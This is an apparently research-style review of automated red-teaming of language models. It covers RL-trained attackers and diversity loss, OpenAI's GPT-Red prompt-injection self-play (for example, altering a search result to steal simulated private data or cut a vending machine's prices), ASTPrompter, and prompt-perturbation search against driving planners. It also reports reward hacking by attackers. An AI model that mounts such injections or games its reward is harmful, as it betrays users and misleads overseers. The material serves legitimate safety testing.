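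The attacker also learns only from prompts that it writes, so once a group of prompts becomes rare in its output, it gets little evidence that they would have worked. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with a fixed set of options, two standard algorithms always lose diversity without the penalty. With the penalty, the good options keep their original proportions once training has converged, which agrees with the formula for $\pi^*$. A real attacker has far more possible prompts than it can ever try, so its training may stop far from convergence.

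Raising $\beta$ to fix this also keeps the attacker closer to a reference model that may be bad at finding failures, as the 1.5% at $\beta=0.2$ illustrates. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the same tradeoff in a different setting, where the penalty lowers accuracy in training but preserves diversity if the original model is reasonably capable.

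### The first attackers, 2022 to 2024

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model to attack a chatbot built on the same model. Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew replies the judge classed as offensive. They fine-tuned the attacker on those questions, then applied reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

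Only the 3.7% figure is an estimate of failure probability, and it applies only to the untrained attacker's questions. The reference model was also an odd choice for finding likely failures, because it was the attacker after fine-tuning on failing questions. The penalty therefore kept new prompts close to known failures rather than to what people normally ask a chatbot.

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) added a diversity term to the attacker's reward. The term used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers, and rewarded the attacker for prompts whose embeddings lay far apart within a batch. Under 1% of the output of GPT-2-xl, an early OpenAI model, was toxic without prompting, compared with 31% in response to the attacker's prompts. Without the diversity term, the attacker wrote prompts consisting almost entirely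 of two ordinary words, and none of these prompts drew a toxic answer. In a second experiment, which tried to get GPT-3 to make false statements, the attacker trained without the term wrote the identical prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

The second experiment also produced a clear case of reward hacking, in which training exploits a flaw in the score instead of achieving what the score stands for. Casper and colleagues tried a judge trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. It classified 95% of the resulting answers as false, up from 61% of ordinary output, but the answers were not especially likely to be untrue. Many were violent or toxic text that made no claim, so neither of the judge's two labels, "true" and "false", fit them. With a new judge, trained on 20,000 of the model's own statements with "neither" as a third label, the attacks drew political misinformation.

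Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, rewarded the attacker for how much each prompt differed from all earlier ones in the same training run, measured by shared word sequences and by embeddings. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewarded the attacker for keeping its choices random but did little on its own to widen coverage. When the target model continued film reviews, this attacker matched the success of plain reinforcement learning with far more varied prompts. Against models that follow instructions, its prompts were both more varied and more successful.

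These additions weaken the connection with likelihood. If the entropy bonus has weight $\lambda$, the best attacker becomes proportional to

$$p_0(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,e^{r(x)/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

When $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, the exponent on $p_0$ is one half, so a failure 100 times as likely as another appears only 10 times as often. The novelty reward weakens the link between likelihood and frequency further. The reward for a prompt falls each time the attacker writes something similar, so a likely failure is rewarded less once training has found it. This suits someone who wants a broad collection of failures, but the attacker's output no longer reflects which failures are common.

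### A general-purpose attacker

Most of these attackers were trained to cause one kind of failure. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, set out to train one that could pursue goals described in plain words, including goals it had not seen in training. They used 15 goals to train Qwen3-8B, such as eliciting insults or threats, and held out six others, all involving code or control characters in the output. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. An attack earned a reward of −0.2 if its format was unreadable, 0 if it failed and 1 if it succeeded.

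The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which several later studies also use. In GRPO, the attacker writes a group of attacks for the same instruction. The algorithm compares each attack's reward with the group's average and makes those that score above it more likely.

On the 15 training goals, success rose from 34% for the untrained model to 85%. On the six new goals, the same attacker reached 29%, compared with 21% for the untrained model, and a version trained against a different target model reached 38%. The new goals are the harder test because separate detection programs scored them, whereas a larger judge scored the training goals using the same kind of questions that had supplied the rewards. On some of the new goals, no attacker succeeded, because the examples written for the attacker no longer matched what the detection program looked for.

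In preliminary experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues had used such detection programs as the reward, one goal at a time. The program for malware checked only whether the answer contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script and was rewarded for any code it got, harmful or not. When they used many goals and gave the judge written questions, they found no significant reward hacking. The detection programs also missed some code in languages they did not cover.

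Training made the successful attacks slightly less diverse than those of the untrained model. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for differing from a fixed set of attacks by the untrained model. In one configuration, this raised diversity and success on new goals but slightly lowered success on the old ones. In the configuration that had worked best without this reward, training collapsed and the attacker performed very poorly. They could not explain the collapse, and every result comes from a single run. The form of the reward may be part of the problem, because it encourages text that the untrained model would not write, while the divergence penalty discourages such text. The attacks can also differ greatly from the fixed set while still resembling one another.

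### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attacker trained by OpenAI. The paper mainly studies prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power as it had for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published training run for safety.

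The attacker and its targets train against each other, a method called self-play. In each round, the attacker receives a task that a target model is partway through and a goal, such as extracting simulated private data. It may change only one item the target is about to read, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files. It can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. Programs and judge models then check that the attack follows the rules, and an invalid attack earns a reward of 0. If the attack is valid, the target resumes its task with the altered material. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the target earns one if it resists the attack and still finishes the user's task.

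The validity rules partly serve the purpose that a probability model serves for aircraft. They limit the search to changes that a real adversary could make and rule out trivial successes, much as AST's likelihood term discourages a sudden swerve into the test car. But they only divide attacks into allowed and forbidden, so two allowed attacks that succeed equally often receive the same reward, even if one is common and the other bizarre. A smaller part of the training concerned jailbreaks, where a filter also rejected attacks that did not resemble a plausible conversation. Jailbreaks received a graded score based on how close the answer came to the most harmful one possible.

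Wallace and colleagues used the drafts to compare refining one attack step by step with making independent attempts and keeping the best, a comparison that Corbo and colleagues did not make for EvoTox. They gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries for either method. Refinement succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. So feedback from failed attempts helps, at least when the attacker can read the target's full response instead of a single toxicity score. The attacker often also sees the probabilities that the target assigned to its own tokens. These could show that a refusal has become less certain even though the target still refuses, which the toxicity scores of two polite refusals cannot show. The comparison does not show how much each kind of feedback helped.

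GPT-Red outperformed both human attackers and GPT-5.5, the model it started from. On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human attackers with a single try and beat them when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5. On ten new data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

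OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against that model in fewer than 4% of attempts. On one hard class of attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Resistance was lower, from just over 50% to 89%, on attacks and tasks that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training. None of these figures is the probability of failure in ordinary use. The 4% figure could overstate the danger because the test left out the protections that surround a deployed model, or understate it because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

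Wallace and colleagues also encountered mode collapse. With a single target, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack, and attackers that trained while the target stayed fixed were also prone to it. They found that using many targets with different weaknesses encouraged more varied attacks. When they trained an early version against nine fixed targets, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that it had adapted to each. The claim that the finished model's attacks are diverse is based on reading them rather than measuring their diversity.

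### Measuring the loss of diversity

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured attack diversity for smaller models. For each harmful request in a test set, Tava averaged the distances between the embeddings of eight attacks and divided the result by the same average for the untrained attacker. A ratio of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and Tava set 0.75 as the threshold for a clear loss of diversity.

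The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the target was Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and the target was updated once for every two attacker updates. In three runs of 24 attacker updates, the ratio ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. The drop in the ratio came late. In one run the ratio first climbed to 1.66, so a check after the first few updates would have suggested that training made the attacks more varied.

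Part of the drop comes from the measure, because attacks grew longer during training and long texts tend to have closer embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the ratios were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. This was a smaller drop, and the margins of error reached past the 0.75 line. Tava also decided to stop after seeing that the ratios had fallen, which makes the results look somewhat firmer than they are.

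A follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause by changing one part of the loop at a time:

| Training | Ratio after 12 updates | Ratio after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target trains too | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Target stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Target trains too, attacker learns at half the rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

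The attacks narrowed sooner when the target was fixed, which is evidence that the target's growing resistance was not the cause. Training the target delayed the narrowing by about six updates, but the end result was nearly the same. This suggests that self-play against one changing opponent is not enough to keep attacks varied, and it fits OpenAI's experience with single targets. Slower learning preserved more diversity, but partly because the attacker had made less progress. At comparable success rates, the slower-learning attacker's attacks were less varied than those from the ordinary run.

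Tava's evidence suggests that the reward narrowed the range of attacks. At each of the 72 updates in the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks, so each update reinforced a narrower set than the attacker had just written. By the end of the ordinary run, between 83% and 88% of attacks began with the same four words. The divergence penalty had a weight of only 0.005, so by the earlier calculation, an attacker that ignored 99% of the failures would lose about 0.02, compared with a reward of 1 for success.

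This explanation agrees with the theory, but Tava did not test it by changing the reward. Each row of the table is a single run, and the first two rows differed by 0.16 after two updates, when their settings were still identical. The early gap between them is much larger than that, but the exact delay could easily differ in another run.

An attack whose nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks on the same request. Similar prompts therefore tend to give similar results, as the methods for physical systems assume, but the tendency is modest. A second measure, based on shared three-word sequences, hardly changed while the embeddings converged, so a tester who relied on that kind of word overlap would have missed the loss of diversity.

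### What the generators keep of adaptive stress testing

Like AST, these attackers treat the system under test as a black box and learn from the outcome which disturbances lead to failure. A trained attacker can also apply what it has learned to new targets and goals, whereas the tree search on ACAS X started afresh for every pair of aircraft.

These attack generators mostly do without a miss distance, and they can because the failures they look for were not rare even before training. Perez and colleagues' untrained attacker succeeded 3.7% of the time, and Padmakumar and colleagues' succeeded 34% of the time. In GRPO, the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails, because no attack beats the average. In Tava's first study, the attacker could learn from only 39% of the groups at the start, but from 89% at the end. If only one attack in 10,000 succeeded, Tava's rounds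 of 1,536 attacks would produce a single success about once every six or seven rounds. Pass-or-fail rewards would then give the attacker almost nothing to learn from, whereas in aircraft testing a miss distance guides the search when failures are this rare.

The objective still contains a likelihood term, but the term serves a different purpose. For ACAS X, the probabilities described how aircraft fly. For an attack generator, $p_0$ is usually a language model instructed to write attacks, so a high probability means that a prompt is typical of that model's attacks, not that a user is likely to send it. The penalty keeps the text fluent and slows the collapse, but it cannot show that a failure is likely in use. Ranking the finished attacks by a better model of users' prompts would not fully fix this, because the most likely failures may not be among them. ASTPrompter, named after adaptive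 stress testing, explicitly includes the likelihood of the text in its reward.

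## ASTPrompter: searching for unsafe continuations of likely text

In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to apply adaptive stress testing (AST) directly to language models. The group includes Kochenderfer, who helped invent AST, and published an earlier version under the same main title (Liu, Hardy and colleagues, 2024). ASTPrompter rewards text that is likely under the target model, whereas most attack generators keep their prompts close to what an attacker model would write anyway.

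ASTPrompter targets base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that teaches a chatbot to answer questions and refuse requests. They just continue the text they are given. The attacker model adds a passage to an ordinary opening, the target model continues from there, and the two alternate for three turns. An unsafe continuation by the target counts as a failure.

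### The reward

The reward for one turn is

$$R=\alpha\,u(y)+\zeta\,u(a,y)+\gamma\,\frac{\log p(a\mid s)}{n}.$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the attacker's passage of $n$ tokens, and $y$ is the target's continuation. The judge's score $u$ runs from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, $p$ is the probability under the target model, and $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

The first term rewards the attacker when the target's text is unsafe. The second scores the attacker's passage and the target's continuation together, because two texts can be harmless separately but offensive in combination. It also rewards the attacker for writing something offensive, even if the target's continuation is harmless. The third term is the average log-probability per token of the attacker's passage, which equals minus the logarithm of its perplexity. It is at most zero and rises toward zero as the passage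 becomes more predictable.

Suppose the three reward terms have invented weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. If the judge scores the continuation 0.8 and the two texts together 0.9, and the passage has an average log-probability of −3 per token, the reward is 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.4. A harmless exchange that scores 0 on both and averages −2 per token gets a reward of −0.2.

### Learning from pairs

ASTPrompter trains the attacker with identity preference optimization (IPO), a method that learns from pairs of texts in which one is better than the other. The attacker writes two passages for the same opening and the target continues both. Call the passage with the higher reward $a^+$ and the other $a^-$. If $\pi$ is the attacker and $\pi_0$ the model it started from, each training step reduces

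$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi(a^-\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_0(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid s)}.$$

$h$ measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the better passage. It starts at 0, and its target is $1/(2\beta)$. The experiments used $\beta=0.01$, so the target was 50, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by $e^{50}$. As with the divergence penalty in other attack generators, a small $\beta$ lets the attacker move far from its starting point.

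This update uses only the order of the two rewards, not the size of the gap, so a pair with rewards of 1.4 and −0.2 counts as much as a pair with −0.20 and −0.21. This matters most early in training, when failures are rare. Before training, only about 4% of GPT-2's exchanges with a copy of itself were toxic when read together, so in roughly nine pairs out of ten neither passage led to a failure. In those pairs the judge's scores are close to zero, and the likelihood term mostly determines which passage is preferred. From most of them, the attacker therefore learns to write more predictable text but learns nothing about failures.

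Because failures were scarce, Liu and colleagues mixed in known ones. With probability one half, they replaced a pair with one made from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 English prompts known to draw out toxic text. They cut a prompt at a random token and used the first part as the opening. They labeled the real second part the better passage and the attacker's continuation the worse one, assuming that the real text would always be more toxic. The attacker therefore does not have to find its first failures by itself, which makes this search easier than the one on ACAS X.

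Over several turns, the pairs form a tree. Both branches of the first pair become openings for new pairs, so three turns produce 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs. The program builds a new tree from the current attacker as training proceeds, so the attacker can learn from the target's responses to its latest attacks. But each pair is ranked on the reward from its own turn, so a bland first passage gets no credit for steering the text toward a failure in the third turn. AST adds up rewards over the whole run, which credits early disturbances that lead to later failures.

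### The headline results

The openings came from a corpus of 3,103 Reddit samples. The experimenters filtered out toxic ones so that the attacker, not the opening, would cause the failure, and kept 30% of the corpus for testing. The 2025 version used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as its judge, while the 2024 version used Detoxify, a smaller classifier of toxic language. Each result comes from a single random seed, so it is unknown how much results would vary between training runs.

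Hardy and colleagues used ASTPrompter to elicit unsafe output from Llama 3.1 8B in 39.0% of cases, compared with 7.4% for the best baseline, a model fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts. The baseline was trained on the same toxic prompts that ASTPrompter mixes into its training, so the difference is reasonable evidence that the search does more than imitate them.

According to the published summary, ASTPrompter's success rate is 5.1 times higher and its inputs are 2.1 times more likely, but the two multiples use different baselines. The first compares ASTPrompter with the fine-tuned model, although 39.0 divided by 7.4 is 5.3, and the paper's transfer table has a different rate for the same pairing. The second compares it with AdvPrompter, another trained attack generator. AdvPrompter's passages had a log perplexity of 4.415, compared with 3.667 for ASTPrompter, which gives a perplexity ratio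 of $e^{4.415-3.667} \approx 2.1$. AdvPrompter succeeded no more often than the fine-tuned model, so the success claim holds against both baselines, but the likelihood claim applies only to AdvPrompter.

The perplexity ratio of 2.1 is also a per-token figure, meaning that the average token was 2.1 times as likely. If two passages were each 20 tokens long, one would be about three million times as likely as the other ($e^{0.748\times 20}$).

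The multiples in the 2024 version also need care, because their baseline is an untrained attacker, the weakest of the comparisons. Liu and colleagues reported toxicity about 10 times that baseline for GPT-2, 12 times for GPT-2 XL, 21 times for TinyLlama and 3 times for Llama 3.1 8B. The GPT-2 XL figure comes from an attacker trained on the smaller GPT-2, and the attacker trained on GPT-2 XL itself reached only about 5 times the baseline. The attacker trained on Llama drew toxic output from it 8.0% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the fine-tuned baseline. The 2025 version found the reverse, but it used a different judge, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how much the method improved.

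The change of judge could account for some of the reversal. Detoxify is biased toward profanity and often misses hostility that contains none, and most of Llama's failures were hostile but not profane. In one printed conversation, an unremarkable comment about a misdirected reply leads within three turns to a calm paragraph that links Muslims with terrorism without using a slur or swear word.

### What likelihood costs

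Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward and retrained, with GPT-2 as both attacker and target:

| Training | Log perplexity of attacks | Toxic target output | Toxic when read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.10 | 33.3% | 85.9% |
| No reward for the target's own toxicity | 2.89 | 29.1% | 83.8% |
| No reward for combined toxicity | 2.75 | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| No reward for likelihood | 3.97 | 74.9% | 93.4% |
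| No known toxic prompts | 3.04 | 23.6% | 76.8% |
| No likelihood reward or known toxic prompts | 4.00 | 83.2% | 95.4% |

Without the likelihood term, attacks succeed more than twice as often, and the average token is about 2.4 times less likely. The printed example from this attacker degenerates into a string of obscenities. When Liu and colleagues gradually raised the weight on likelihood, with TinyLlama as both attacker and target, attacks succeeded less often. Hardy and colleagues present this tradeoff as a strength because a tester can adjust one number to favor effective attacks or likely ones.

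The third row is more surprising. The term that directly rewards a failure of the target makes little difference, while the term that also counts the attacker's own words is essential. Liu and colleagues explain that toxic output is rare, so an attacker rewarded only for the target's toxicity seldom gets any reward, whereas writing toxic text itself is easy to learn and often makes the target follow. That is probably right, but it means that much of what the attacker learned was to write toxic text. In the full method, more than half of all exchanges were toxic when read as a whole, although the target's own part was not. In many of these, the toxic text must have come from the attacker, just as an oncoming car can cause a crash by swerving into the test car.

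### Averaging changes which attack is likeliest

AST adds up log-probabilities, while ASTPrompter divides the sum by the number of tokens because Liu and colleagues define likelihood as the inverse of perplexity. The two measures can rank attacks differently.

A passage of 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −2 per token has a total of −20, while a passage of 40 tokens averaging −1.8 has a total of −72. The target would produce the first passage $e^{52}$ times as often as the second, a factor of about $4\times10^{22}$, even though the second has the higher average.

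An attacker can hide an improbable phrase by adding predictable text. Suppose five tokens have an average log-probability of −6, for a total of −30. Adding 45 very predictable tokens that average −0.5 lowers the total to −52.5, so the passage becomes much less probable, but it raises the average to −1.05.

Averaging is still reasonable because every added token lowers the total log-probability, so an attacker rewarded for the total would do best to write almost nothing. Both measures rank passages of equal length the same way, so fixing the length, or comparing only passages of equal length, would avoid this problem and stay closer to AST.

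Averages also favor text that is more predictable than ordinary writing. The attacker trained on GPT-2 XL reached a log perplexity of 1.24 against that model, compared with 3.46 for an untrained attacker. This raised the average token's probability from about 3% to about 29%. A printed conversation between the trained attacker and its target consists largely of near-identical questions about how things felt at school, in college and at work. It scores very well for likelihood, but most people would probably not consider it typical text.

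### Failures and harmless text on one scale

In AST, the wide gap between bonus and penalty keeps harmless runs from outscoring failures. ASTPrompter has no such gap. The judge's two scores can add at most $\alpha+\zeta$ to the reward, so a harmless passage outscores any failure if its average log-probability is higher by more than $(\alpha+\zeta)/\gamma$. With $\alpha=\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, this threshold is 4 per token, well within the range of the experiments, where the log perplexity of attacks on GPT-2 ran from 0.009 to 9.9. For example, a failure with two judge scores of 0.9 and an average log-probability of −6 would get a reward of −1.2, while a harmless exchange with judge scores of 0 and an average log-probability of −2 would get −1.0.

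Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, explain that in driving simulations, an algorithm rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those actions and never find a failure. Liu and colleagues respond that their attacker is a language model, so its text should not become extremely improbable unless training breaks it, and the judge's scores should then dominate the reward. That holds if $\gamma$ is small enough, but success falls at higher weights, which shows that the balance depends on the choice of $\gamma$.

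A very small $\gamma$ also has a drawback. The search favours the most severe failures over the most likely ones, because the judge's score is graded, unlike AST's fixed bonus. With weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, a failure that scores 0.9 twice beats one that scores 0.6 twice unless the milder one is likelier by more than 6 per token.

IPO's update needs only a ranking, so a tester could rank any failure above any harmless exchange and rank failures against each other by probability. This method, which neither version describes, would need a threshold for the judge but no weights. The rankings would still depend partly on chance, because the target samples its continuations.

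### Likely for the model or likely among users

ASTPrompter takes its probabilities from the model under test, so they measure how likely that model would have been to write the attacker's passage itself.

That is the right question in one setting, when a base model writes a long text unattended. Each part of its output becomes the input for the next, so an attacker's passage represents text the model might produce on its own. Liu and colleagues point out that models can produce toxic text after innocent openings because their training data contains so much of it. Even here the sampling settings matter, because a model run at a low temperature samples from a different distribution than the one used for $p$.

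The target's probabilities are a poor guide to what people type, and the 2024 results contain some evidence of this. Prompts that people wrote to provoke chatbots, taken from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, had log perplexities between 4.2 and 5.7 under the four targets. Text from untrained attacker models had log perplexities between 2.6 and 3.5, so the targets assigned lower probability to the human prompts than to the model-written text. The gap may be smaller for ordinary users, who aren't trying to provoke the model.

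The measure also changes with the target. The same attacker, trained on GPT-2, produced passages with a log perplexity of 3.1 when GPT-2 was the target and 4.9 when Llama was, so the average token was about six times less likely with Llama. This difference doesn't reflect any change in user behavior, so a tester interested in likely user prompts needs a different distribution to measure their likelihood.

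### Attacks that work on every target

Hardy and colleagues found that their attacks transfer between Llama, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and TinyLlama. The success rate varied with the attacker and hardly at all with the target. The 2024 version, with different models, has much the same pattern:

| Target | Attacker trained on GPT-2 | Attacker trained on this target | Untrained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
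| GPT-2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 43.7% | 26.0% | 2.9% |
| TinyLlama | 32.6% | 88.8% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4% | 8.0% | 2.2% |

The 43.7% was printed as 4.37%, which must be a misplaced decimal point because the figures in that row would be impossible if it were correct. In the first column, the rate stays between 33% and 45%, although the targets range from a small 2019 model to one with 8 billion parameters. In the second column, where the attacker also changes, the rate ranges from 8% to 89%.

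One explanation is that all these models share a weakness, perhaps because they learned from similar text. If so, testers could find failures on a small model, which takes less compute, and expect them to recur on a large one.

The other explanation is simpler and seems more likely to account for most of the pattern. A base model has learned to continue a text in the style in which it began. If the attacker writes something vicious, any competent base model will tend to produce a vicious continuation, because that is an accurate prediction. The success rate then mostly measures how toxic the attacker's own text is. The combined text of Llama and the attacker was toxic 90.5% of the time with the GPT-2 attacker and 19.3% with the attacker trained on Llama. Llama's own text followed the same order, at 45.4% and 8.0%, though part of that agreement is automatic because the combined text includes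 Llama's.

One useful test would give the targets passages from real forums that are as toxic and as predictable as the attacker's. If the models continued those just as badly, the search would have shown little more than that base models imitate. Another test could follow Lee and colleagues' comparison of ACAS X with TCAS and reward the attacker for passages that one model continues safely and another does not, so that it gets no reward for failures common to every model.

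It is also less clear what the specification should count as a failure for a text predictor than for an aircraft. A near mid-air collision is a failure whatever led up to it, but continuing an insult with an insult may not be a failure for a model trained to predict text.

### Using the attacks to harden GPT-2

Liu and colleagues tried using the attacks as training data. They built pairs from Reddit openings, with the trained attacker's passage as the bad example and an untrained model's passage as the good one. They then trained GPT-2 on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method closely related to IPO.

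In four tests, using two attackers and openings from two datasets, the hardened model's own text was 41% to 53% less toxic, with an average reduction of 45%. Combined toxicity fell by only 8% on average, but this figure understates the target's improvement because it includes the attacker's words, which hardening the target can't change.

Hardy and colleagues argue that likely attacks make better negative examples than unlikely ones. The 2024 test does not settle this because it compares the hardened model only with the original, not with a model trained on less likely attacks. A new attacker trained against the hardened GPT-2 would also be a harder test than the old attackers.

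### Why base models, and the stated limitations

Liu and colleagues started with base models because these models simply continue text, so the probability of a passage has a clear meaning. They also wanted failures that developers could find and train away before deployment. Attacks on chatbots usually imitate a user who is deliberately trying to break the model, and such prompts may be far from normal use. Hardy and colleagues add that low-perplexity attacks are harder to filter out, so developers have reason to look for them even if users would seldom write them.

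The 2024 version lists three limitations. First, the judge scores text without its social context and is biased toward profanity. Second, the experimenters chose the weights to bring the terms to a similar scale, without tuning them carefully or deriving them from theory. They saw no clear relation between the weights and the kinds of attack they found, which usually turned to politics, sex or swearing.

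The third is that the method does not yet handle models trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues expect attacks on those models to need fluent prompts that ask for something specific, and they stress that fluent text is not the same as likely text. Extending ASTPrompter to chatbots would also mean reconsidering $p$, because the attacker's text would replace a user's message, which the target model doesn't normally write.

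## Tree search over the inputs of a language model that drives a vehicle

When a language model controls a vehicle, a program writes its prompts from sensor readings, so a tester can list in advance everything in the prompt that may change. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) uses this to apply AST to language models that choose driving actions in a simulator. Its method uses tree search and treats the system as a black box, like the original tests of ACAS X, so unlike ASTPrompter, it doesn't need token probabilities.

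### From text to 240 prompt settings

The simulated car drives on a multi-lane highway. At each step, a program describes the scene in words, giving the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the model's car and of the five nearest vehicles. The prompt also states a preferred driving style and usually includes three worked examples from similar scenes. The model reasons in text and picks one of five actions: accelerate, decelerate, move left, move right or carry on as before.

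The search freezes the drive at one moment and varies only the prompt. It can make nine changes:

- ask for a conservative driving style, or ask for an aggressive one;
- remove the positions, the speeds, the accelerations or the lane details (four separate changes);
- remove the worked examples;
- add small random errors to the readings;
- shuffle the order of the vehicles and of the details about each one.

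Every prompt uses one of the two driving styles and includes at least one of the four kinds of reading, which allows 15 combinations of readings. The last three changes can each be on or off. This gives 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 prompt settings, few enough to try them all.

The search can only find failures within this list. For each environment, Chakraborty and colleagues wrote by hand both the list and the program that generates the prompts, and they describe this work as difficult and time-consuming.

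Shuffling leaves every fact in place, so a model that changes its decision because of it is hard to defend. Removing the speeds, however, takes away information that a driver needs, so a sensible model might well decide differently or become less sure. In a preliminary test without any search, shuffling drastically affected how often decisions changed, whether or not the readings contained errors.

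### Scoring repeated decisions

For each setting, the program writes five prompts, and the target model answers each one at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Chakraborty and colleagues tried three ways to score how undesirable a set of five answers is.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the possible actions. If action $a$ appears $C_a$ times in $N$ answers, the entropy is

$$-\sum_a \frac{C_a}{N}\log\frac{C_a}{N}.$$

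Suppose the model decelerates three times, accelerates once and moves left once. The three shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The largest possible value for five actions is $\log 5$, or 1.61, so the normalized entropy is 0.95 / 1.61 = 0.59.

Action diversity multiplies the values of $1-C_a/N$ for all the actions. In the same example, the product is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256. Dividing by the largest possible product, $0.8^5$ or 0.328, gives 0.78.

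Five answers can split in only seven ways, so each of these scores has only seven possible values:

| Split of the five answers | Entropy | Action diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 3, 2 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both scores rank the splits in the same order and differ only in how far apart they place them. The spacing matters because the search averages the scores. Action diversity rises steeply as soon as the model's outputs begin to split between two actions, while entropy rises more evenly.

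The third score is the negative of the simulator's reward, averaged over the five answers. The simulator rewards speed and penalizes collisions, so a crash raises this score, but so does driving slowly. Computing the score also requires a reward function for the environment, which a tester may not have.

### The search step by step

The search builds a tree in which each branch is one change to the prompt and each node is the setting reached so far. One pass works like this:

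1. Start at the top, where the only choice is the driving style.
2. At each node already in the tree, choose a change by the rule below.
3. On reaching a new setting, write five prompts, collect five answers, score them and store them.
4. Give each change a reward equal to the new score minus the score of the setting before it.
5. Continue to the depth limit, then use the rewards to update the averages along the path.

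*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the usual rule for the second step, which is to choose the change $a$ at node $s$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

$Q$ is the average total reward that has followed this change, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried this change there, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose a node has had 20 visits and $c$ is 0.5. Removing the speeds has averaged a reward of 0.30 over 15 tries, and shuffling has averaged 0.20 over two. The rule gives 0.52 for removing the speeds and 0.81 for shuffling, so the search tries shuffling again despite its lower average.

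Storing the answers makes the search repeatable, as replaying seeds did for ACAS X, but the search then keeps relying on the first five answers, which may be unrepresentative by chance. A model that chooses among three actions with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% gives five identical answers about 2% of the time, and the search would then record that setting as perfectly consistent.

A tree is an odd structure for this problem because the scene is frozen, so removing the speeds and then the positions gives the same prompt as removing the positions first. Chakraborty and colleagues count 17,320 paths to the 240 settings, or 12,232 excluding those that remove all four kinds of reading. In an aircraft encounter, the order of the disturbances does matter because the aircraft keep moving.

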